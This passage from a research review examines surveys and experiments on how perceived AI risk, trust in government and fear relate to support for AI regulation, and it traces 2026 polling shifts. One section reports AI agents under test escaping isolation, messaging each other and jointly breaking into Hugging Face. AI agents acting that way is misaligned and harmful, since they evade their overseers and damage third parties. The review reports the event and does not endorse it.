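| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variation in support explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor. People who score one standard deviation (SD) higher on risk (1.62 points) rate their support for slowing AI down about 0.76 points higher on the seven-point scale. One SD more trust in government (1.56 points) goes with a rise of 0.25 points. The coefficient for trust in companies shrinks when risk is added to the model, and disappears when predicting support for bans. That would happen if people who distrust AI companies want bans because they think AI is dangerous.

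Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation, but this holds only with the other kinds of trust held constant. In the raw data, the correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI down is −0.05, or practically zero. The model without risk shows why. Trust in government has a correlation of 0.50 with trust in companies and 0.39 with trust in AI, and both of these lower support. Ignoring the other factors, the implied raw correlation is

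0.23 − (0.27 × 0.50) − (0.37 × 0.39) ≈ −0.05.

Suppose Ruth and a colleague are equally suspicious of AI companies and chatbots, but the colleague trusts the government more. The model predicts that the colleague will want AI slowed down more than Ruth does. But a person who trusts the government probably trusts the companies too, which lowers support for slowing AI, and the two effects cancel out. So the finding doesn't mean that most supporters of regulation trust the government.

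The result for trust also depends on how trust was measured. The scale combines one question about trusting governments on AI with two about whether governments have the power to regulate it. With the trust question alone, the coefficients in the full model fell to 0.08 for both outcomes, and the raw correlations with support were negative, at −0.28 for slowing AI down and −0.20 for bans. So part of the positive result comes from the belief that governments are able to control AI. This belief is closer to external efficacy than to trust, and its link to support fits the idea that people back an action more when they think it can work.

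On average, respondents rated their trust in governments at 3.09 out of 7 and their agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI rules effectively at 4.79. Americans in 2023 seem to have doubted governments' trustworthiness more than their power to regulate AI.

### What Germans thought of the European Union's rules

Bullock and colleagues' predictors did not include whether people thought existing rules were too weak, but a German survey measured this. The polling company forsa telephoned a probability sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over on 26–28 June 2023 for the federal government's press office. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the answers with a Bayesian network in *Understanding support for AI regulation*.

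A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each question in the survey is a point and arrows join the questions whose answers are linked. Each point has a table of probabilities that depends only on the points with arrows leading into it. In a simplified version of the German network, one arrow leads from fear that AI will become uncontrollable to the judgement of the European Union's rules, and another leads from that judgement to support for legal requirements. The probability of any combination of answers is then

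P(fear, judgement, support) = P(fear) × P(judgement | fear) × P(support | judgement).

The vertical bar means "given". No arrow goes directly from fear to support, so fear doesn't help predict support once a person's opinion of the rules is known. A computer program chose the arrows by searching for a diagram that fitted the answers well without being too complicated. Cremaschi and colleagues repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples of the data and combined the results into one diagram.

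Unlike an ordinary regression, the network can show chains of associations, and it doesn't assume that each factor adds the same amount for everyone. The table gives the network's estimates for people with different opinions of the EU rules, which were still a proposal at the time.

| Opinion of the EU's AI rules | Share of respondents | Want legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93.4% |
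| Appropriate | 49% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 11% | 72.9% |
| Don't know | 8% | 87.6% |
| Everyone | 100% | 90.0% |

In this survey, people's opinion of the rules was the strongest predictor of support, ahead of voting intention and recent exposure to AI in the media. But believing that officials were doing too little made hardly any difference. People who thought the rules too weak were only about one point more likely to want legal requirements than people who thought them appropriate. Almost all the difference came from the one in nine who thought the rules too strict, whose support was about 20 points lower.

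This may be partly because 90% of respondents already wanted legal requirements, which left little room for a rise. The question was also yes-or-no, so it couldn't distinguish people who wanted a few rules from people who wanted strict ones.

Cremaschi and colleagues measure the strength of predictors with Sobol indices, which divide the variation between groups by the total variation in an outcome: *S* = Var(E(*Y* | *X*)) / Var(*Y*). They report 32.9% for opinion of the EU rules, but applying the formula to their own probabilities gives 0.0040 / 0.0897, or about 4.5%. For contact with AI in the media, they report 12.3%, while the formula gives about 1.7%. The published percentages seem to have been multiplied by a common factor. This doesn't change the ranking, but the 32.9% figure is not good evidence that opinion of the EU rules explains a third of the variation in support.

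The survey also included a statement worded as an emotion, "I fear AI will become uncontrollable". Among people who strongly agreed, 48% thought the EU rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives the effect on support for legal requirements. For the most fearful, it is

(0.48 × 93.4%) + (0.35 × 92.2%) + (0.09 × 72.9%) + (0.08 × 87.6%) ≈ 91%.

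The same calculation gives 88% for the least fearful. More fearful people judged the rules much more harshly, but their support for having rules at all was only about three points higher.

A Bayesian network can't establish which answer influences which, although its arrows look like causes. The rules of probability allow the link between fear and judgement to run in either direction:

P(fear) × P(judgement | fear) = P(judgement) × P(fear | judgement).

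The answers fit equally well whether Germans thought the rules too weak because they feared losing control of AI, or feared losing control because they thought the rules too weak. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions of influence in advance, for example by not allowing opinions of AI to influence age or voting intention. That is sensible for age, but it is an assumption, not a result. They acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can't support conclusions about causes.

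The network also includes only the survey's questions, which didn't measure trust in government. Although 77% of respondents hadn't heard of the EU rules, only 8% said they didn't know what to think of them, so at least 69% gave an opinion of rules that were new to them. Many of them were probably expressing a general feeling about whether the authorities do enough.

### Risk and trust in seven countries

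Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people from Dynata's online panels in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, with the highest support in China (5.59) and the lowest in India (4.77).

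The researchers estimated how support differed between people within the same country who were alike on the other factors in the model:

| Group | Compared with | Difference in support (points on the 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| See AI as more of a risk | See AI as more of an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Neutral between risk and opportunity | See AI as more of an opportunity | −0.21 |
| High trust in government | Low trust in government | +0.12 (not significant) |
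| High trust in technology firms | Low trust in technology firms | +0.13 (not significant) |
| High knowledge of AI | Low knowledge of AI | +0.26 |
| High education | Low education | +0.66 |
| High income | Low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 and over | Aged 18–34 | +0.60 |

Perceived risk again predicts support, but education, income and age predict it about as well. Older people tend to want more regulation than younger people who see AI as equally risky, which helps explain Annenberg's finding that older Americans want more regulation without being especially pessimistic. Bullock and colleagues found a similar but smaller age difference.

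Support was lowest among people who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity. People who choose the middle of one scale may choose the middle of the next without thinking much about either. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, so careless answers are a real possibility.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary policies and chose one from each pair. The policies could aim to protect people's safety or promote innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, differences in choices show each feature's effect.

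People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so these pairs can't show a preference. In the rest, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time, a clear majority but smaller than the 80% who chose caution in the Fox News poll. The experiment may be closer to a real political choice, because it gave people two desirable aims and other features to consider.

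People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly. People with high trust in government more strongly preferred rules made by governments over rules made by firms, and even those who trusted technology firms slightly preferred governments. Trust in government therefore seems to influence who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules.

### Why the findings on trust disagree

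Bullock and colleagues found that trust in government was associated with more support for regulation, while Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association. The two results differ less than this suggests. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate is also positive, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.28 points, so their data are compatible with no effect and with one nearly half as large as the effect of perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues' effect is also small when they use only the question about trust.

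Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions asked. Bullock and colleagues asked about governments' role in AI and their power to regulate it, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in the national government in general. People can have a low opinion of their government and still think it can inspect AI companies.

The outcomes also differ in how much they commit people to. Someone who distrusts the government can easily agree that AI "requires regulation," but supporting a slowdown or a ban on some AI is a larger commitment. Hetherington argues that trust in government matters when people have to give something up, so he would expect it to matter more for bans than for a general statement.

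The link between trust and support may also depend on the country and the date. Americans' confidence in the government on AI depends on which party holds the presidency, so those who trusted it could have been mostly Democrats in 2023 and mostly Republicans, who are less keen on regulating AI, in December 2025. Across seven countries with very different governments, a positive association in one can cancel out a negative one in another. Lundgren and Tallberg let the level of support differ between countries in their model, but they assume that trust has the same effect in all of them.

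The findings on trust in companies are harder to reconcile. In the American study, people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing AI down, but in the seven countries, trust in technology firms went with slightly more support for regulation. This positive association was statistically significant when Lundgren and Tallberg reran their model to predict only whether people agreed that AI requires regulation. Bullock and colleagues asked whether AI developers put safety before profits and can control their systems, and people who believe this have less reason to want rules. Confidence in technology companies in general may instead go with confidence in institutions of every kind, including regulators.

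The American study therefore gives some support to both predictions about distrust. Distrust of government went with less support for governance measures, as Hetherington predicts, and distrust of companies went with more, as the economists' model predicts. Neither result is strong. The effect of government trust is small, and controlling for perceived risk cuts the effect of company trust by about half for slowing AI down and eliminates it for bans. The seven-country study supports the economists' claim that people who distrust their government still want rules, but counts against the other part of their account, because people who distrust technology firms wanted no more regulation than people who trust them. The German study didn't measure trust, so it can't test either prediction.

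### Other explanations for the same patterns

Like the climate survey by Hickman and colleagues, all three studies surveyed each person only once, so people may have formed their policy opinions before the beliefs that seem to explain them. If Ruth wants AI slowed down to protect her job, she may start to agree with other arguments against AI, including that it could cause human extinction. Her answers would then contribute to the same association between perceived risk and policy support as those of someone who worried about extinction first.

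General political discontent could also link the answers. A person who thinks the country is badly run may distrust the government, expect new technology to go wrong and want someone to stop it. If discontent were the only reason perceived risk and support go together, the correlation between them would equal discontent's correlation with risk multiplied by its correlation with support. Bullock and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between perceived risk and support for slowing AI down, so discontent would need to correlate at about 0.77 with each (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.60).

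That is implausibly high. Distrust of governments on AI, a rough measure of discontent, has a correlation of 0.31 with perceived risk and 0.28 with support, and the product of the two is about 0.09. With correlations of this size, discontent could explain only a small part of the association between risk and support. But discontent or some other omitted factor could easily produce an effect as small as that of trust in government. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how satisfied they were with the economy, and adding those answers to their model of support for regulation would be a simple check.

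People's habit of agreeing with statements can also inflate the numbers. Bullock and colleagues asked people whether they supported regulation that slows AI down and whether they opposed it. If people answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8 on a seven-point scale. They add up to 8.3, so there was a little automatic agreement. It may have affected answers about bans more, because every statement about bans was in favour of them and every statement about risk described AI as harmful. The coefficient of risk is larger for bans than for slowing AI down, but people who think AI could cause extinction also have good reason to prefer a ban.

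The evidence on emotion is more limited than the word "risk" may suggest. Bullock and colleagues asked whether AI is likely to cause harm, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether it is a risk or an opportunity. People can answer both questions calmly. Only the German survey used the word "fear", and agreeing with "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" may mean little more than expecting that to happen. None of the three measured anger, so they can't show whether people who are angry about AI want different rules from people who are afraid of it.

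## Experiments on fear, control and messages about AI risk

In the German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed, fear of AI might have made people think the rules were too weak, or thinking the rules were too weak might have made them afraid. An experiment can settle questions like this because the researchers decide what each participant reads.

Researchers could toss a coin for each of 2,000 people to decide whether that person reads an alarming article about AI or one about gardening. Politics and job worries don't affect who reads which article, so the two groups will contain similar numbers of pessimists, Democrats and nervous employees. They will also be alike in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the group that read about AI then wants more regulation than the other group, the cause must be either the article or chance.

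Statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce:

margin = 1.96 × √(*s*² / *n*₁ + *s*² / *n*₂),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5 on a seven-point scale, the margin is 0.13 points, so chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 0.3. The result still applies only to that article, those participants and the few minutes after they read it.

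### Officials who use AI and the feeling of losing control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a working paper by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, reports an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain, recruited through Prolific. Each participant read three short descriptions of how "your country" handles tax returns, welfare applications and bail. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description.

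After each description, participants rated two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control, such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | What it described | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | Staff do the work, slowly and with some mistakes | 3.21 | 4.14 |
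| AI benefits | AI does the routine work faster and more consistently | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Dependency | The same benefits, but staff can no longer check or replace the AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Contestability | The same benefits, but people struggle to challenge a wrong decision | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Assessability | The same benefits, but nobody knows how the AI decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Hearing only about the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point but also made people feel slightly less in control. Also hearing about a drawback lowered trust by about half a point and raised the feeling of lost control by more than a point. In the dependency version, 82% scored above the midpoint for lost control, compared with 45% in the version with human officials. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a drawback wanted the government to use less AI.

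The rise in trust may have little to do with AI. The version with human officials emphasizes delays and errors, and in the welfare scenario an application takes four to six weeks. People may trust a government more when its services work. A version in which the government hires more staff and the delays disappear could have tested this.

The fall in trust is also less consistent than Wuttke and colleagues suggest. They describe the effects as robust in all three policy areas, which is true of the loss of control. But in the welfare scenario, the dependency and contestability versions lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, and neither change was statistically significant. Trust was already lowest there when human officials did the work, so it had less room to fall.

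The effects on felt control are large partly because the versions describing drawbacks are blunt. One describes a tax authority "at the mercy of the AI system", and participants then say whether the country is losing control of important decisions. The questions mention only "this country", so some participants may have answered about the imaginary country they had just read about.

A pilot with 301 other people came close to measuring external efficacy by asking how far they agreed that someone the state had treated unfairly could effectively challenge the decision. Agreement fell by 0.90 points in the contestability version, but also by 0.69 in the dependency version and 0.80 in the assessability version. The three descriptions seem to have given people much the same impression, so the experiment can't show which drawback matters most.

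This experiment varies how governments use AI, not whether they regulate it, and no version told participants that officials had failed to control AI companies. A participant could be horrified by a tax office that runs on AI and still have no opinion about how Congress regulates AI. The experiment is also not a fair test of compensatory control theory, which predicts that people who feel powerless will rely on the government, because here the government caused the loss of control.

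### Headlines about extinction

Some critics of the AI industry argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people from Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

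Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

The table shows how much the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from the control group's. "Capability" combines ratings of how likely AI is to cause a harm and whether it could. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and a dash marks comparisons the article doesn't report.

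| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The allowance matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for three or four to look significant by chance.

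The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction is the May result of −0.42, which narrowly missed significance after the allowance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The two results average about −0.16 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction is probably slight. In February, warnings about extinction also made people rate immediate harms as more likely, which suggests that alarm about one kind of risk can spread to others.

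The control group is a weakness because it read nothing, so any difference between the groups could come from reading about extinction or just from thinking about AI for a minute. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a study of AI experts, used a better baseline by having its comparison group read a news story about AI that left out existential risk.

Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion is also about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that their conclusion leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

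Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in February whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May about their support for AI policies and feelings towards AI. The main article does not give these results, but the data are in a public archive, so other researchers could use them to test whether frightening headlines made people want more regulation, at least in 2024.

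### Choosing between messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using online panels with quotas and weights. They wanted to find out which messages about AI risk would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random.

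Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well because people can't call everything important. But it shows only how messages compare with each other. In a simplified version, a message's score is

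(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

Because there was no group that read nothing, the scores would be the same whether every message made people twice as likely to sign a petition or none had any effect. Respondents also didn't have to sign anything. They predicted their own behaviour, which people often do badly.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score of messages about existential risk partly to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death. But messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and they scored noticeably higher in the same study, which casts some doubt on this explanation. People may instead find extinction by AI less likely or harder to picture. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm.

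In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw the danger to their own work as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. If Ruth thinks this way, a message about jobs could frighten her without making her angry with Congress. The paper was written to help campaigners mobilise the public, but a ranking of messages can't show that switching from extinction to jobs would do that.

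### Whether more detail makes people more worried

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible harms from AI. *Study Report*, by Travis M., shows that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. Job losses came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth, and the possibility that AI systems might suffer came last.

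In a small experiment within the study, a randomly chosen half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each harm. The other half read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to ask the parents for money. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 4, was only 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

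Travis M. takes this as evidence that extra information makes no difference, but the sample was too small to show that. If the standard deviation of people's average scores was about 0.9, the margin of error on the difference was about 0.18 points. The true effect could then be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.3. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised ratings by 0.25 to 0.28 on a scale with the same number of steps, so the two results don't conflict.

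Both groups read about all 16 harms, so the comparison also measures the effect of extra detail, not of warnings in general. Participants rated their general concern about AI at the start and end, which could show whether the study as a whole had worried them. But this before-and-after comparison had no control group, because everyone read at least the definitions.

### What a missing control group costs

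A Harvard lecture on 11 March 2026 shows the problem more clearly. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 audience members gave before and after the event.

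The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the 89 raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. Newcomers moved most:

| Had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 |
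| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | −4 |

Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting model as it would be if moves up and down were equally common. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but this doesn't show what caused the shift. People who had just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone, and then saw the same question again, may have felt that a higher number was expected of them, even though their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this possibility.

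A control group would have shown how much people's answers change without the talk. If a similar audience had answered before and after an hour-long astronomy lecture, and its average had risen by 2 points, only about 4 of the 6 points would be due to Soares's talk. Without that comparison, the talk could account for all of the rise or very little of it.

The organisers could have improved the design at no cost by asking a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it, so that nobody answered the same question twice. This would not have removed the pressure to please the speaker or made the audience typical of the public. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for a rise. After the talk, 96% agreed.

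The question also told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so in effect it asked how dangerous AI would be if governments did almost nothing. If Kestin and Soares had left this assumption out for a random half of the audience, the difference between the halves would have shown how much safer people expected government action to make AI.

### A test of perceived government inaction

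A limited search, mostly of preprints, found no experiment that told people their government had or had not acted on AI and then measured their emotions or support for rules. It also found no randomised test from 2025 or 2026 that compared how fearful, angry and hopeful messages about AI affect all three of people's concern, sense of efficacy and policy support.

One experiment comes close. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and believing that its most advanced AI model had feelings or other experiences of its own. Some then learned that there were no safeguards, others that there were, and a control group learned nothing about them. Among AI researchers, 20% of the control group opposed the project, compared with 56% of those told that there were no safeguards. Learning that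 there are no safeguards can therefore change opinions a great deal, but the project belonged to a company, and the experiment measured support for the project, not for laws.

A direct test would need at least six groups, each reading a true article of about the same length:

| Group | What the article describes |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A new use of AI, with no danger and no politics |
| Risk only | AI agents that broke into companies' computers |
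| Government acting | The same break-ins, and the AI laws that some states have passed |
| Government unwilling | The same break-ins, and bills that Congress could have passed but didn't |
| Government unable | The same break-ins, and specialists who doubt that any government could check the most advanced models |
| Pressure works | The "government unwilling" article, and a campaign by voters that got a law passed |

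After reading, participants would separately rate how afraid, angry, powerless and hopeful they felt, and say whom they were angry with. They would also answer questions about their trust in government and AI companies, and about whether people could do anything about AI alone, together or through their representatives.

The researchers could measure support for policy with existing questions. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agree that "AI requires regulation", but average agreement was already high, so support has little room to rise. Bullock and colleagues used statements on slowing AI down and banning some kinds of it, which leave more room. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how predictable AI's consequences are. Reusing that question would show whether the "government unable" article changes people's view of AI itself.

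Participants should also get the chance to do something. They could sign a real petition, send a message to their representative or read more about AI. Declining to read more would be a sign of avoidance, which opinion questions miss. The theories expect different results:

| Theory | Groups to compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal theory | Unwilling and unable | More anger when the government is unwilling, more fear or resignation when it is unable |
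| Extended parallel process model | Pressure works and unwilling | Fewer people avoid the subject or call the risk exaggerated when pressure works |
| Compensatory control | Risk only and neutral; unable and risk only | The risk article raises support for government authority; the "unable" article raises faith in something else, such as science |
| Group-based control | Unwilling and acting | More people want to join a campaign or union when the government is unwilling |
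| Anxiety and protection | Risk only and neutral | More fear and more support for protective rules after the risk article |
| Anger and participation | Unwilling and unable | More signatures and messages when the government is unwilling |
| Distrust lowers support | Unable and acting | Less support for AI programmes that the government runs, especially costly ones |
| Distrust raises support | Unable and acting | Support for strict rules on companies holds up even when the government seems incompetent |

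To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 15.7 / *d*² people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, requires about 390 people per group and 2,400 in all. The effects of the "unwilling" and "unable" articles might differ by only half as much. Detecting that difference would take about 9,400 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

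Two problems would remain even with a large sample. Most Americans already think the government has done too little, so an article about inaction would tell many of them nothing new. The "government acting" article could change more minds, and the researchers should treat it as at least as important. People may also judge the risk by what the government does. Ruth might read that Congress has ignored the break-ins and decide that they can't have been serious. If her fear then fell, it would be because she thought the danger was smaller, not because of avoidance. Participants should therefore rate the seriousness of the break-ins as well as their feelings.

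A second questionnaire two weeks later would show which effects last. Earlier research on voting found a difference between anger and worry, which suggests that some effects would fade. A feeling that disappears within two weeks is unlikely to influence an election months away.

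## What people did and how opinion moved during 2026

Nobody has run that experiment, but events in the second half of 2026 resembled it. Americans read that AI agents had broken into a company's computers, heard staff at AI companies warn of extinction, and saw their president refuse to slow the industry down. Then they voted in a national election. There is no comparison group, because everyone got the news at about the same time.

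### From the July break-in to the September warnings

On 11–13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The Straits Times reports that neither company knew about the break-in at first. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI systems.

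Early in September, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly quit because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

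President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

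Company heads asked for a slower pace and the president said no, which gave people who wanted a slowdown someone to blame. After that, it was hard to believe that the government was failing to act only because it didn't know how. Appraisal theory predicts more anger in that situation, but the best surveys of anger about AI came too early to test this. The National AI Opinion Monitor, which found that 30% of Americans were angry, finished its interviews on 1 August.

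### Which changes in the polls are real

The table compares answers to the same question before and after some or all of these events. The last column gives the largest change likely to occur by chance. It assumes that Navigator Research questioned about 1,000 people each time and that weighting widened its margins as much as it widened Annenberg's. It also assumes that Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac each had the same margin of error in both of their polls.

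| Question | Earlier | Later | Change (points) | Chance could produce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research: AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) | +14 | 3.9 |
| Navigator Research: wants more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) | +6 | 5.5 |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos): AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 | 4.2 |
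| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 | 4.7 |

Only the first of these changes is clearly real. The share of people who put AI among their top five issues rose in every survey, reaching 11% in August and 16% in September, and ten points of the 14-point increase came after August. No other issue that Navigator Research tested grew as much during the year. By the last survey, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

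The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39% was the highest since the pollster began asking in March, but a 3-point rise in a month could easily be noise. Quinnipiac described its result as little changed.

YouGov's polls look more dramatic than Quinnipiac's but don't contradict them. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for the Economist on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry during a week of warnings. YouGov interviewed people while the warnings were fresh, and it asked Americans how serious the risks are. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, and a break-in at Hugging Face doesn't change what a chatbot does for someone at home.

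### Why importance rose more than dislike

Suppose Ruth, the invented legal secretary, thought in March that AI would do her more harm than good. Her five priorities for Congress were inflation, jobs, healthcare, taxes and crime. By October, after reading about the break-in and the resignation, she had replaced crime with AI. She would give Quinnipiac the same answer both times, because she already expected more harm than good in March, but Navigator Research would record a change in her priorities.

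Many Americans were probably in her position. Concern about AI had been high and stable since 2023, so the events of 2026 gave people less reason to change their views than to care more about them. Importance also had much more room to grow, because it started at 7%.

The rise in importance may not be entirely about AI agents, though. Navigator Research conducted its October interviews a month before the election, when candidates in several states were campaigning against data centres. A respondent who was angry about a data centre near her home might well have chosen "AI" from a list of issues. The warnings and the campaign peaked in the same weeks, so the timing can't separate their effects. A pollster could help separate them by listing AI and data centres as two issues.

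Someone who ranks an issue in her top five also may not be willing to change her vote, attend a meeting or give up a useful tool because of it.

### Boycotts, protests and cutting down

The theories disagree about whether frightened people act or avoid the subject. The best-known boycott fits the view that people act when they have someone to blame. Desmarais reports in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* that "QuitGPT", a proposed boycott of ChatGPT, surged in popularity after OpenAI agreed in February to let the US Department of War use its AI in military operations. The boycott was a response to one company's decision and came five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is better evidence of anger at OpenAI than of fear that AI will escape human control. Some people who expressed interest in the boycott may also not have stopped using ChatGPT.

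Street protests about AI safety have been small. In early October, "a small group", according to Fortune, held up signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on the subject. By contrast, 64% of American adults, well over 150 million people, think AI is developing too fast. Protest size is a poor measure of how many people are frightened, because protesters need free time, a nearby event and some belief that protesting will help. They are also likely to be more confident and more political than most people who share their worries, so their reasons aren't a reliable guide to everyone else's.

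Many more people say they have changed their own habits. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, published on 10 July 2026, before the break-in, found that 42% deliberately limited their AI use, mainly because of privacy and security. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults said the September warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. The vast majority of those who had changed their habits were using AI less, not giving it up.

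The two surveys describe different kinds of behaviour. Someone who worries about privacy and stops typing personal details into a chatbot reduces her own risk, as the extended parallel process model predicts for people who feel able to act. Using a chatbot less out of worry about extinction does almost nothing to reduce that danger. People who do this may be trying to feel better, as the model predicts for those who feel powerless, or they may see it as a protest.

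Opinium's result also depends on people knowing why they changed their habits. Someone who had already grown bored with a chatbot could agree that the warnings made her use it less, especially if the pollster had just mentioned them. Records of how often the same people used AI before and after September would be better evidence.

AI use remained widespread after the warnings. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October, found that half of Britons used it every week. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 adults on 12–18 October, found that about half of Americans used chatbots, up substantially in recent years. Only 8% were using them to find information about the election. In the spring, the Quinnipiac University Poll had already reported that Americans were using AI more while their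 views of it worsened.

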